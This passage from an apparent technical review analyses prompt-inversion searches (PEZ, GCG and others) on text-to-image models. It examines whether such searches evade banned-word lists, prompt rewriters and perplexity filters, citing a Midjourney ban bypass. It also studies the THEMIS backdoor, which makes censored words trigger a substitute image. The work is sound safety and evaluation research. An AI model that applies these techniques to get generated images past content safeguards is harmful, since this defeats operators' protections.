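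GCG achieved a higher CLIP similarity than PEZ, but its pictures and wording resembled the originals less. Williams and colleagues suggest that PEZ may stay closer to the subject because its optimiser keeps shrinking the numbers in the soft prompt, which may discourage reliance on a few odd tokens. They also conclude that CLIP similarity is a poor stand-in for the relation between prompts and pictures. That is fair at the top of the scale, where higher similarity stopped producing better pictures. Lower down, the score evidently has some value, since PEZ used nothing else and roughly matched a good captioner.

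The search can use the diffusion model itself instead of CLIP similarity. Mahajan, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting*, add noise to the target picture and look for the tokens with which Stable Diffusion 1.5 best predicts that noise. They found that the prompt matters mainly when there is a lot of noise. When they added little noise to a picture of a snowy cabin, the model predicted the noise about equally well whether the prompt described the cabin or was "Two dogs playing". Their method, PH2P, therefore uses only the noisier half of the diffusion steps. On COCO, pictures generated from its prompts had a similarity of 0.77 to the originals, compared with 0.72 for PEZ. With all the steps included, PH2P also scored 0.72, so changing the loss was not enough by itself to improve on PEZ.

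The improvement also takes far more computing time. Liu and colleagues measured 191 seconds per picture for PEZ and nearly ten hours for PH2P. In their tests on COCO, PEZ scored 0.725 for similarity between pictures, and Visually Guided Decoding, the search led by a language model, scored 0.804. Their new method scored 0.906, but it copies the starting noise from the target picture as well as recovering a prompt. On another dataset, their prompts scored 0.807 without the copied noise, almost the same as Visually Guided Decoding, so most of the apparent progress in that case came from the noise. Copying the noise requires the target picture, which someone trying to produce a blocked picture usually doesn't have.

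On COCO, Liu and colleagues found that PEZ's strings had a similarity of only 0.209 to the target pictures, while ordinary captions scored 0.264. This reverses the order that Williams and colleagues found, which is odd because PEZ tries to maximise this similarity. The most likely reason is that the search and the scoring used different CLIP models, or that the settings for PEZ were poor. Either way, a string's high score in one encoder seems fragile.

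### Six hidden concepts

Zheng and Fang had auditing in mind. Someone may have trained an image model to add things the prompt doesn't mention. In an earlier study by other researchers, for example, prompts about a president writing a speech produced pictures of a president in a red tie. An auditor with the prompt and the pictures would want to recover a description of whatever the prompt leaves out.

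In the six cases of this kind, the hidden concepts were a bald president in a red tie, an old Chinese person, a female professor, a yellow wall, a dark-skinned doctor, and Einstein in a top hat. A language model wrote each concept into ten complete prompts, and Midjourney generated 50 pictures from each. Einstein wears a top hat in these pictures because the prompt asked for one. None of the cases tested a model with a hidden habit, so the experiment shows how well a search can describe something visible in a set of pictures but gives little evidence about how models with planted backdoors behave.

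Each search received the prompt without the hidden concept and the 500 pictures, and added ten tokens to the prompt to raise its average CLIP similarity to the pictures. Zheng and Fang call this similarity alignment. To check whether the tokens meant anything, they had a second language model label each one as explicitly related to the concept (1 point), implicitly related (0.5) or unrelated (0). The average over all tokens is the token grounding,

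$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s(t_i), \qquad s(t_i) \in \{0,\ 0.5,\ 1\}.$$

They compared seven optimisers. PEZ, GCG and AutoPrompt use gradients, EmbGA and DiscreteGA are the genetic algorithms described above, and EvoPrompt and OPRO use a language model to generate candidates. With the large budget, the genetic algorithms kept 4,000 strings at a time, GCG and AutoPrompt worked from shortlists of 512 tokens, and PEZ ran from 1,000 random starts. The matched budget reduced each of these numbers to 100. EvoPrompt and OPRO had 100 candidates in both cases, because a single run took more than four and seven hours respectively. A second experiment used 300 COCO photographs, strings of fifteen tokens, and about 200 seconds for each method.

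| Method | Grounding, large budget | Grounding, matched budget | COCO alignment | COCO grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.321 | 0.067 |
| GCG | 0.072 | 0.056 | 0.465 | 0.089 |
| AutoPrompt | 0.080 | 0.035 | 0.463 | 0.095 |
| DiscreteGA | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.413 | 0.109 |
| EmbGA | 0.088 | 0.034 | 0.445 | 0.114 |
| EvoPrompt | 0.077 | 0.077 | – | – |
| OPRO | 0.077 | 0.077 | – | – |

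PEZ comes last in every column. Its grounding of 0.024 over ten tokens amounts to about one plainly relevant token in every four strings. In three of the six cases under each budget, PEZ scored exactly zero, so none of its five runs on those cases produced even a loosely related token. The other methods also did poorly. EmbGA, the best with the large budget, averaged less than one plainly relevant token per string, and Zheng and Fang do not claim that any method reliably recovers a whole concept. As in the comparison by Williams and colleagues, higher scores did not always come with more relevant words. GCG had the highest alignment on COCO, but both genetic algorithms found more words that described the photographs.

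Token grounding measures whether an auditor reading the string would learn what is in the pictures. It is a strict measure of whether the string works as a prompt. A string containing "top", "hat" and eight nonsense tokens would score only 0.2, though it might well make the model draw Einstein in a top hat. Zheng and Fang did not generate pictures from the recovered strings, so their results don't show whether the strings produce the concept.

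### Why PEZ looks strong in 2023 and weak in 2026

The two COCO scores measure different things. Wen and colleagues got 0.674 by comparing pictures with pictures, while Zheng and Fang got 0.321 by comparing a string with pictures, which gives much lower scores even for good prompts. The 0.321 counts as poor only because GCG reached 0.465 with the same encoder and photographs.

In 2023, Wen and colleagues compared PEZ with only two other gradient methods, its close relatives AutoPrompt-SGD and FluentPrompt. GCG did not exist yet. GCG and the original AutoPrompt both test many candidates at each step, which helps when the aim is to maximize one encoder's score.

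The two studies also used different encoders. Wen and colleagues searched with a large CLIP model that shares its text encoder with the image generator. Zheng and Fang used the much smaller ViT-B/32 for every method, and their hidden-concept pictures came from Midjourney. A small encoder may make it easier for the search to find meaningless strings with high scores, although that would affect GCG too.

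Computing time may matter most, because PEZ needs many more steps than GCG to do well. Zheng and Fang used PEZ's share largely for extra random starts, 1,150 of them in the 200 seconds for COCO. If this left too few steps for each start, PEZ never ran long enough to do well. Nobody seems to have checked this by running PEZ on the same pictures with a few starts and 3,000 steps.

Even so, newer methods beat PEZ in studies by Mahajan and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, both of which compared pictures with pictures, as Wen and colleagues had done. The evidence conflicts on whether PEZ or GCG finds more sensible words. Williams and colleagues found PEZ's strings closer to the original prompts, while Zheng and Fang found the opposite with their labels. Readability has become a goal of its own. *EDITOR* (2025), which starts from an automatic caption, measures readability by how predictable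 the text is to a language model, and measures the likeness of the pictures separately.

### One object for another

All of these averages hide large differences between concepts, which the experiments of Shahgir and colleagues bring out. They started from pairs of prompts that differ in one noun, such as "A swan swimming in a lake" and the same sentence with a horse. The search kept the first prompt and added tokens to the end to maximise

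$$\cos(H(\text{target}), H(x)) - \cos(H(\text{original}), H(x)).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt with the added tokens, and $H$ is the text encoder's full output matrix, flattened into a vector. Unlike PEZ's loss, this score covers the rows that the diffusion model uses. The search is a variant of GCG that changes several tokens at once.

They ran it ten times on each of 100 pairs and generated five pictures from each resulting string with Stable Diffusion 2.1. A string succeeded if at least three of the five pictures showed the new object without the old one. A vision-language model judged the pictures and agreed with the majority of three human judges in 86% of cases. CLIP, which they also tried as a judge, agreed in only 70%. Of the strings, 26.4% succeeded. On another 1,000 pairs, generated automatically from COCO captions, 18.9% succeeded.

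Success depended heavily on the pair, and often on the direction of the swap:

| Setting | Swap | Success | Reverse swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming in a lake | swan to horse | 0% | 90% |
| Swimming in an aquarium | turtle to fish | 0% | 90% |
| Dancing in the rain | robot to human | 0% | 60% |
| In the sky at sunset | plane to hot air balloon | 80% | 0% |
| Reading in a library | man to woman | 70% | 50% |

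Strings succeeded more often when Stable Diffusion could reliably draw the target from a plain prompt, and when the target was closer than the original object to what the model drew with a blank token in place of the noun. Given a blank token for something swimming in an aquarium, Stable Diffusion tends to draw a turtle, which may be why turning a fish into a turtle is easy and the reverse is so hard. When both conditions held, 60% of the strings succeeded, compared with fewer than 5% when neither did. These groups contained only 27 and 19 pairs, and in the larger set the gap was narrower, 34.9% against 8.7%. How natural the target sentence sounded compared with the original made practically no difference.

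The tower prompt is probably easier than these swaps. Shahgir and colleagues counted a picture with both objects as a failure, but someone who asks for a tower on fire wants both the tower and the flames, so the word "tower" can stay in the prompt. The added tokens have to produce flames, but they don't have to override a word for something else. Whether they succeed may still depend on the scene, since Stable Diffusion might add flames more easily to a factory chimney than to a lighthouse in the snow.

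## Can such a string pass a word list on a model the searcher cannot inspect?

The searcher can easily pass the word list by excluding the banned tokens from the search. Getting the picture is harder because the searcher has to find the string on an open encoder, and the service's private encoder may respond to it differently.

### A test of spelling

A word list is the weakest block against this kind of search because it tests letters, while the image model works from the text embedding. The numbers also favour the searcher. If an operator bans 100 of the 49,152 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary, the share of eight-token strings that contain none of them is

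$$\left(1-\frac{100}{49152}\right)^8 \approx 0.98.$$

With 1,000 banned tokens it is still 0.85. This count exaggerates the searcher's freedom, since almost all of the remaining strings are unrelated to fire and the operator will ban the most useful tokens first. In the toy table of four words, banning "fire", "flame" and "candle" in turn lowers the best available cosine from 1 to 0.90, then to 0.6, then to 0. A longer list can never raise the best cosine. But English also has "blaze" and "inferno", other languages have their own words for fire, and there is a flame emoji. No operator would want to ban words such as "orange", "smoke" and "sirens", which together may suggest a fire without naming it. An experiment could measure how fast the best cosine falls as a real list grows, but none of the studies of PEZ seems to have done so.

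Each new entry also blocks harmless prompts. A ban on the substring "fire" also blocks "fireflies", "firefighters" and "Firenze", the Italian name for Florence. If the filter ignores spaces to catch a word typed in two halves, it will find "fire" in "the street as if I remembered it". This affects every user for as long as the entry stays on the list, while the searcher only has to run the search again, which took about three minutes per picture when Liu and colleagues timed PEZ.

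### The photograph behind a ban

Wen and colleagues tried this on Midjourney in 2023. The service had banned prompts containing the substring "Afghan" because of a copyright issue over the famous photograph of an Afghan girl. The researchers could not inspect Midjourney's model, so they searched on an open text encoder, with "Afghan girl" as the target and the banned word excluded from the result. Midjourney accepted the resulting string and generated a picture that reproduced the photograph.

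They then removed more sensitive words from the string, as if Midjourney had added them to its list, and the search bypassed those restrictions too.

A person would not have written this string as a paraphrase. Wen and colleagues point out that it seems to link Sharbat Gula, the subject of the photograph, with the Taliban, which is wrong. The link presumably came from the encoder, which learned from captions on the web. This kind of search picks up whatever appears near the subject in those captions, true or not.

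The demonstration consists of a few pictures from one service more than three years ago, with no success rate. The target was also favourable, because the photograph appears all over the web under many different captions. Many different prompts can therefore lead an image model to it, and the model may have memorised the picture itself. The photograph was also the whole request, so the string didn't have to preserve anything else. Someone who wants a picture of a particular tower on fire needs a string that adds the fire without changing the tower. The demonstration also didn't include a comparison with plain rewording, so we can't tell whether a person could have got the same picture by describing it in other words.

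Still, one success shows that a list can fail in this way, and the reason it failed does not depend on the photograph. Wen and colleagues suspect that only "complete feature-based content detectors", which judge what a prompt or picture represents instead of how the prompt is spelled, might be enough, but they did not test one. A word list may be worth having anyway, because it takes almost no computation and stops the many users who type the obvious word and give up.

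### From one text encoder to another

When someone types a hard prompt into another model, that model processes the text with its own tokenizer, embeddings and encoder. A soft prompt can be used on another model only after it is projected onto real tokens, which loses most of its content. *EDITOR* measured a cosine similarity of only 0.167 between optimised embeddings and the nearest tokens.

Whether the string still works after the move depends on how far the two encoders agree. Let $f$ be the encoder the searcher has and $h$ the one in the service. The search finds a string $s$ for which $\cos(f(s), f(\text{target}))$ is high, but the picture depends on $h$. A simple model shows what to expect. Suppose that a string's score in each encoder, measured from the average string, is the sum of a part $q$ that both encoders share and a quirk that is particular to each. If these parts are independent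 and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, a string with score $x$ in $f$ has an expected score in $h$ of

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,x.$$

If the encoders' quirks vary as much as the part they share, half of the gain is lost when the string is used on a different encoder. The loss should be smaller between two encoders trained on similar captions. Real scores won't follow this formula exactly, but it explains why optimizing further against one encoder may gain little on another.

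Readable strings may lose less of their effect when moved to another model. The best evidence comes from language models. Wen and colleagues used PEZ to optimise ten-token prompts on GPT-2 Large, with and without an extra loss term that rewards fluent text, and then tested the prompts on other models. When the task was to sort news stories into four topics, both versions were about 77% accurate on GPT-2 Large. On the larger GPT-2 XL, the fluent prompts scored 67.6% and the others 59.5%, against 52.4% with no optimised prompt. The results for the less fluent prompts varied widely, so the gap is uncertain.

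Another task was to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Fluent prompts found with GPT-2 Large raised accuracy from 52.8% to 63.3% on a version of T5, a Google language model with a quite different design and vocabulary. Prompts found without the fluency term raised it to 61.1%. A soft prompt reached 93.4% on GPT-2 Large itself, higher than any hard prompt, but it could not be tried on T5.

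Steering a classifier towards the right answer constrains a prompt much less than describing a picture does. PEZ's image loss also has no fluency term.

### Measured transfer between image models

The most direct measurement for images comes from Devulapally, Agarwal and colleagues (2026). In *Interpretable Prompts made Edit-Friendly*, they took strings that several methods had found for reference photographs, ran them on three image models without searching again, and measured the CLIP similarity between the new pictures and the originals. Their own method uses a language model that fills in all the words of a prompt in parallel, with CLIP guiding its choices.

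| Source of the prompt | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devulapally and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Visually Guided Decoding | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| PEZ | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| BLIP-2 caption | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Florence-2 caption | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

PEZ's scores did not drop sharply on any of the three models. It scored about the same on SDXL as on Stable Diffusion 2.1, even though SDXL has two text encoders, both different from Stable Diffusion 2.1's single CLIP encoder. All three encoders share CLIP's vocabulary, so they at least receive the string as the same tokens.

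FLUX.1, probably the version in this test, takes only a summary vector from CLIP. Its detailed representation of the prompt comes from T5, which Google trained on text alone. T5 also divides text differently, so a run-together word that is one token in CLIP may become several, and an emoji may have no token at all. PEZ's gibberish prompts still scored 0.07 higher on FLUX than on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the same gain as the readable prompts of Visually Guided Decoding, even though one would expect these differences to hurt gibberish more. Every method's average score was higher on FLUX, and the lead of Devulapally and colleagues' own method over PEZ shrank from 0.06 to 0.03. These averages don't support their claim that the older methods' prompts degrade more when moved to another model, particularly FLUX.

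The rise presumably reflects FLUX being a better image model, so it isn't evidence of improved transfer. The captions' scores are also surprisingly low. In Williams and colleagues' tests, BLIP-2's captions and PEZ's strings gave pictures about equally close to the originals, but here PEZ scores 0.09 higher than BLIP-2 on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Scoring the pictures with a CLIP model may favour strings found by searching on CLIP.

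One of the PEZ strings suggests how a prompt could fail on a model with a different text encoder. For a sepia drawing of a dragon's head, PEZ returned "dragons", "kraken" and "diablo", but also "hadoop" and "databases". Hadoop is software for processing large amounts of data, and the connection may be that a well-known publisher of programming manuals puts old engravings of animals on its covers. CLIP could have learned this from pictures of books. T5 was trained only on text, so an image model that uses it would have to learn the connection in its own training. The word "dragons" probably works with any encoder, but an operator who wanted to block dragons would ban it first. PEZ could use it here because no words were blocked.

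Other results are loosely consistent with this. In *STEPS*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) search by estimating which combinations of tokens are promising instead of following a gradient from one string to the next, and they report better transfer between models than earlier searches achieved. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) adapted prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and reused them on four other models. Its largest advantage over rival methods was on Stable Diffusion 3, which adds T5 to two CLIP encoders. But it measured how highly an automatic judge rated the pictures and did not try to recover a particular concept.

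*EDITOR* reports less encouraging results for PEZ. It shows images that two hosted models, DALL-E 3 and Ideogram 2.0, generated from PEZ's prompts, and reports that the prompts often missed the intended concept. These are a handful of unscored examples in a paper that proposes a competing method, but they are the closest match in the recent literature to the situation of a searcher facing a closed service.

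### What a service now does with the string

A current service may do much more than check a prompt against a word list before generating an image. When OpenAI offered DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT, a language model rewrote the user's request before the image model received it, which may be one reason the strings did badly there. The thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 adds still more processing between the user's string and the picture.

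A PEZ string depends on its exact tokens, which a language model that rewrites prompts may not keep. Given "campfire", "milkyway" and six nonsense fragments, the model would probably write a sentence about a campfire under the stars. That sentence would keep the concept because two of the tokens are ordinary words. If the string had worked only through odd associations in CLIP, the rewriter might drop the tokens it depended on, and the image could then show something else.

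Checking the prompt against the word list after rewriting can also catch strings that would have passed the same check beforehand. Suppose the operator has banned "fire" and a user submits a string that only hints at it. If the rewriter detects the hint, it will probably write "fire" or "flames" in plain English, and the check will find the word. This check is easy to add, but it relies on the language model interpreting the string roughly as the image model would, and there seem to be no measurements of how often that happens.

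An operator may be able to catch the string because it is gibberish, by refusing prompts whose perplexity is above some limit. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which a language model would have to choose at each step. On COCO photographs, *EDITOR* reports a perplexity of about 8,800 for prompts recovered by PEZ, compared with 222 for PRISM and 81 for its own method. Starting PEZ from an automatic caption instead of random tokens lowered the figure from about 15,700 to 3,000 on a set of Flickr photographs, with practically no change in the similarity of the pictures, but 3,000 would still stand out. A strict limit would also reject some ordinary prompts, because many people write strings of keywords, names and misspellings, and it would not stop a fluent prompt such as "a tower in flames".

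Services also describe checks that don't depend on spelling, such as Sora 2's classifiers for prompts and frames. Against such a system, avoiding the banned words gets the string past only the first check.

No published test seems to have tried PEZ on a service of this kind with a concept blocked. The Midjourney demonstration had a block but dates from 2023. The transfer table covers newer models, but the researchers ran them without filters and asked for ordinary pictures. Some of the newest open models have moved further from CLIP. FLUX.2, for example, reads prompts with a general-purpose language model, and no one seems to have published a test of PEZ strings on it either. *PromptEvolver* (Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It lists scores for PEZ beside those of prompts run on a small version of FLUX.2, but notes that the older methods used different image models, so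 the pictures are not directly comparable.

Their own method searches without any encoder. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, writes ten descriptions of the target picture. The image model draws three pictures from each, and an image-similarity score ranks the descriptions. The vision-language model then merges pairs of good descriptions, with the target picture again as input, and occasionally corrects details. Five rounds produce 60 prompts and 180 pictures, which took a little over six minutes per target on an open model. On a hosted service, 180 requests for nearly the same picture would be far less conspicuous than the thousands that some other searches need.

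On COCO, evolving the descriptions raised the similarity of the pictures to 0.83, compared with 0.79 when the vision-language model wrote all 60 descriptions at once and the method kept the best. People saw less of a difference, preferring the evolved version in 521 of 956 comparisons (54.5%). Most of the similarity evidently comes from the model's ability to describe a picture well.

For a searcher who only wants to reproduce an ordinary picture on a closed service, this method looks better than PEZ. It needs no gradients, and a rewriter would probably preserve the meaning of a readable description. But a vision-language model asked to describe a burning tower will almost certainly write "fire" or "flames", and a word list will block the description. Someone would have to forbid the vision-language model from using those words and then check whether the image model still drew the flames,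 which Buchnick and colleagues had no reason to try.

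## Why did PEZ prompts fail against a backdoor built on blocked words?

The PEZ prompts most likely failed because they stayed too close to the blocked words. Wu and colleagues, who tested PEZ against their own backdoor, THEMIS, give this explanation, and their experiments with synonyms and misspellings support it. The PEZ test alone can't confirm it because they did not report a measurement of whether the backdoor activated.

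Unlike a word list, a backdoor in a pseudo-word can react to words that its publisher never listed. To get past it, a searcher needs a string that is far enough from the listed words to avoid triggering the backdoor but still means "fire".

### A teapot in place of a fire

THEMIS is meant for publishers who control only the pseudo-word's vector, while the user runs an unrestricted model at home. The publisher can't stop that model from drawing a fire or a tower. They can only block the pairing of the pseudo-word's subject with a censored word. Since the vector works with only one version of the model, they at least know which version to train against.

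Wu and colleagues assume that the user cannot train a pseudo-word because they lack either the photographs or the skill. Anyone who can run PEZ probably has the skill, so the protection depends on the photographs being scarce. The method therefore makes more sense for a private person, or for a building too new to appear in the model's training data, than for the Eiffel Tower, which is only a convenient test subject.

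Training starts from the ordinary loss of Textual Inversion and adds a second term:

$$\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y(v)))\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z^{(i)}_t,t,\tau(y(v)\oplus w_i))\|^2.$$

Here $v$ is the pseudo-word's vector, and $y(v)$ is a prompt that contains the pseudo-word, such as "a photo of S\*". The publisher censors $N$ words, and $y(v)\oplus w_i$ is the same prompt with the censored word $w_i$ inserted. The noisy latent $z_t$ comes from a photograph of the tower, and $z^{(i)}_t$ comes from a picture of an unrelated object, such as a red teapot. The left-hand term trains the vector to produce the tower from ordinary prompts, while the sum trains it to produce the teapot when a censored word is present. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

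The sum is slow to compute because each censored word needs its own pass through the diffusion model. With ten words, training took nearly 5.5 times as long as usual. For one of their two models, Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the sum with random sampling. Half of the training examples pair an ordinary prompt with the tower, and the other half pair a randomly chosen censored word with its teapot. Five photographs of the subject and two pictures of each substitute were enough.

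A publisher might prefer a tower without flames to a teapot. An earlier version of the work, *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), tried this by using photographs of the subject as the substitute pictures, but the protection success rate was only 67%, compared with 100% for a plain logo. The tower photographs also made the pseudo-word worse at following ordinary prompts, because training rewarded it for drawing the tower regardless of the other words in the prompt.

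### What the success rate counts

For prompts that contain a censored word, the protection success rate (PSR) is the share of images that human judges find do not match the prompt. If "a photo of S\* on fire" produces five images of a teapot, two of a tower without flames, and one of a burning tower, the PSR is 7/8. Wu and colleagues recruited 100 judges aged 21 to 30 and asked them questions of the form "does this image represent a photo of \* on fire?" They did not tell the judges what the study was about, and they mixed in harmless images to disguise its purpose.

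The tests covered four kinds of content from OpenAI's policy for DALL-E, with the burning tower as an example of deception. The base models were Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the original latent diffusion model, which has a different text encoder, based on BERT. PSR was between 95% and 100% for all eight combinations of content and model.

Models often fail to draw what someone asks for, so these figures should be compared with a baseline. Without any backdoor, an ordinary pseudo-word already had a PSR of 25% for fire on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The backdoor raised it to 98%, so the share of pictures that matched the prompt fell from 75% to 2%. The backdoor barely affected pictures from ordinary prompts, which had a similarity of 0.813 to the real tower with it and 0.812 without it.

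You can't tell from PSR alone why a picture failed to match, because a picture of a teapot counts the same as one of a tower without flames. Wu and colleagues therefore also measured how similar the pictures were to the teapot. With "fire" in the prompt, the similarity was 0.71 for the protected pseudo-word and 0.56 for the ordinary one. A score near 0.7 suggests that the backdoor was triggered, while two unrelated pictures might score near 0.55.

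### Words that nobody listed

The backdoor doesn't depend on the exact phrase or its position. In training, the censored word always came before the pseudo-word, as in "a photo of a burning S\*". Yet the PSR was 100% for "a depiction of a S\* on fire" and 99.5% for "Fire, S\*", which contains only part of the censored phrase. CLIP's encoder passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the pseudo-word's row in "S\* on fire" contains nothing about fire. The later rows must therefore carry the combination that triggers the teapot.

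This kind of backdoor also reacts to synonyms. Wu and colleagues trained one on a single word, looked for nearby words that were not on the list, and encoded a full prompt containing each of them. The cosine similarity between these prompts and the one with the censored word ranged from 0.66 to 0.76. PSR rose with similarity and stayed above about 85%.

PSR rose as the synonyms became more similar to the original word, and so did the similarity to the teapot, which indicates that the backdoor was responsible. Weak synonyms could also raise PSR, since "combustion" may not produce much of a fire with any pseudo-word, and PSR would count that as protection. But the weakest synonyms should be those least similar to the original word, so PSR would then have fallen as that similarity increased.

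As exceptions, some words were fairly similar to the censored word but apparently did not trigger the backdoor, and PSR was still acceptable. Wu and colleagues suggest that the training, besides linking the censored word to the teapot, may damage the pseudo-word's ability to combine with that word and its neighbours. If so, a substitute for "fire" can fail without any teapot appearing.

Misspellings gave similar results. "Fyre" had a PSR of 94% and "Frre" 95%, although the list contained only the correct spelling. Across eight misspellings of four words, PSR ranged from 89% to 95%. The pictures for both misspellings of "fire" had a similarity of 0.70 to the teapot, almost the same as for "fire" itself, so both had triggered the backdoor.

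Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the tokenizer, which they say can correct typos, but they also report that it splits the misspellings differently from the originals. The encoder must therefore represent the pieces of "fyre" as similar to "fire", presumably because people misspell words in captions too.

The misspellings had cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.92 to the original words, well above those of the synonyms, but the two ranges are not directly comparable because Wu and colleagues compared the encoder's output for whole prompts for synonyms and word embeddings for misspellings. Similarity also had no clear relation to PSR among the eight misspellings. The one with the second-highest similarity had the lowest PSR, 89%. The evidence for the trend therefore comes only from the synonyms, for which Wu and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to scattered points.

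To block a whole family of words, Wu and colleagues group the words by embedding similarity and give each group its own substitute picture, which reduces the number of pictures a single vector has to learn. In a test with three groups, PSR was 96% for words about burning, 94% for words about rebellion and 100% for words about catastrophe. Sometimes the substitutes blended, so that an alarm clock or an elephant statue came out shaped like a teapot, but this does not weaken the protection. However, as the number of groups grew, the pictures from ordinary prompts looked less like their subject.

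It is uncertain how much a publisher can rely on this spread. In the 2023 version, Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the method could stably censor only specific words. They are more confident in the later paper but still recommend listing as many synonyms as possible.

### Why the trigger spreads

Training teaches the model to draw the tower for prompts like "a photo of S\*" and the teapot for prompts like "a photo of a burning S\*". It includes no examples in between, such as "S\* by candlelight" with a picture of the tower by candlelight. The encoder and the diffusion model are continuous functions of the prompt's vectors, so prompts very close to the censored one must also produce something like a teapot. The point where the output changes from the teapot to the tower depends largely on incidental details of training.

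With only one vector to adjust, the publisher has little control over that boundary. When Wu and colleagues used a wider variety of prompts in the backdoor half of the training, the boundary moved too far and the teapot appeared after arbitrary words. They avoided this by varying only the ordinary prompts. They acknowledge some over-censorship in the finished method but don't report how often the teapot spoils a harmless request, such as the tower behind fireworks.

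For PEZ, this kind of spread is particularly unfavourable. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of $s$, the squared distance between them is

$$\|u-w\|^2 = 2(1-s).$$

PEZ's loss for a target phrase is $1-s$, which is half the squared distance between the string and the target. When the target is "on fire", every step that lowers the loss moves the string closer to the trigger. A string with a similarity of 0.9 would be at a distance of 0.45. A synonym with a similarity of 0.66 is farther away, at 0.82, and it already set off the backdoor most of the time. A successful search therefore ends well inside the region where the backdoor fires.

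This argument has a gap because PEZ compares the summary vectors of two strings on their own, while the backdoor depends on how the string combines with the pseudo-word in all the rows that the diffusion model uses. A string could match the summary vector of "on fire" and still behave differently next to S\*, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

### The scores from the PEZ test

Wu and colleagues used PEZ to find a substitute for the censored words and put it next to the pseudo-word S\*. They report two CLIP scores. The image score measures how similar the generated pictures are to real photographs of the subject, and the text score measures how similar they are to the prompt without S\*. A picture of a burning tower should score high on both.

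The PEZ prompts had an image score of 0.4947 and a text score of 0.1901, compared with 0.6242 and 0.2609 for the original word. So the pictures neither resembled the tower nor matched the prompt. Wu and colleagues conclude that PEZ cannot get past the censorship, because its prompts' embeddings are still close to those of the blocked words and trigger the backdoor.

The scores from their main experiment help to interpret these numbers:

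| Wording next to the pseudo-word | Pseudo-word | Base model | Image score | Text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire words | ordinary | latent diffusion | 0.775 | 0.253 |
| Fire words | protected | latent diffusion | 0.528 | 0.206 |
| Fire words | ordinary | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.931 | 0.265 |
| Fire words | protected | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.543 | 0.231 |
| Original word, substitute test | not given | not given | 0.624 | 0.261 |
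| PEZ string | protected | not given | 0.495 | 0.190 |
| New pseudo-word for the censored word | protected | not given | 0.524 | 0.270 |

The PEZ row looks most like the two rows in which the teapot appeared, since both of its scores are low, even slightly lower than theirs. This counts against the simplest alternative, that the string was meaningless and had no effect, because the model should then have drawn a plain tower and the image score would have been higher. The protected pseudo-word scored 0.62 on the latent diffusion model and 0.81 on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with ordinary prompts.

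But a string can be a poor substitute for "fire" and still disrupt the picture. PEZ strings often contain odd fragments with associations of their own, and these might have displaced the tower without adding flames. The image would then show something other than the tower, fire or teapot, and score low on both measures. Ruling this out would require the similarity to the teapot, which Wu and colleagues measured for synonyms and misspellings but do not report for PEZ. They give no PSR for PEZ either, although it wouldn't help much, since such an image would count as a success for the protection.

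The distance between the strings and the listed words is also unreported. The explanation's central claim is that the embeddings "are still close", and one more cosine calculation would have checked it.

The comparison with the original word is also hard to interpret. If the pseudo-word in that row had the backdoor, a text score of 0.261 would be surprisingly high, because the backdoor should have removed the flames. The score makes more sense if the pseudo-word was an ordinary one. In that case, that row and the PEZ row differ in both wording and pseudo-word, so the backdoor may explain only part of the gap between them.

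The same two scores and standard deviations already appear in the 2023 version by Wu and colleagues, which had no PEZ test. The comparison therefore reuses an older measurement, and it's not clear that both rows come from the same model. Wu and colleagues named Stable Diffusion 1.4 as their base model in 2023, but the later paper attributes the same scores for censored prompts to the original latent diffusion model. The later label is probably right, because they describe a pseudo-word of 1,280 numbers, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses 768.

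The latent diffusion model does not use CLIP's text encoder. The researchers don't say which encoder they used for the PEZ search, but if it was CLIP's, the prompt may have lost much of its meaning when they ran it on the latent diffusion model.

### One string, with "flame" in it

Wu and colleagues print one of the PEZ strings, "gurmeeflame", which ends in an ordinary word for fire. They also mention "flames" as a substitute that a publisher should expect. The search evidently did not exclude close synonyms, so this example is little more than the synonym test with a nonsense prefix. Given how the backdoor reacted to synonyms, "flame" would very likely trigger it.

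This makes their explanation more believable for this string but less informative about PEZ in general. A more demanding test would ban every word on a thesaurus page for "fire" and let PEZ search among the remaining tokens. The resulting strings would probably be further from the trigger and might be worse at producing flames. Wen and colleagues did this with Midjourney's word list, removing additional words and searching again.

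The right control would be the same string next to an ordinary pseudo-word. If the tower burns there but turns into a teapot with the protected pseudo-word, the backdoor caught a string that worked. If the tower doesn't burn even with the ordinary pseudo-word, the string never worked. Wu and colleagues include such control pictures among their examples but report no scores for them, and a few examples can't provide a success rate. In the caption, they describe the two other kinds of substitute they tried as cases where the forbidden content appeared without the subject, but they don't describe the PEZ pictures this way.

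### Flames without the tower

The other substitutes failed differently. Wu and colleagues trained one of them, a new pseudo-word for the censored word, from a random vector so that it would not end up too close to the original. It scored 0.524 for the image and 0.270 for the text. The backdoor apparently didn't fire, and the pictures matched the prompt except that the tower was missing. A substitute from another search method had the same problem, scoring 0.565 and 0.272.

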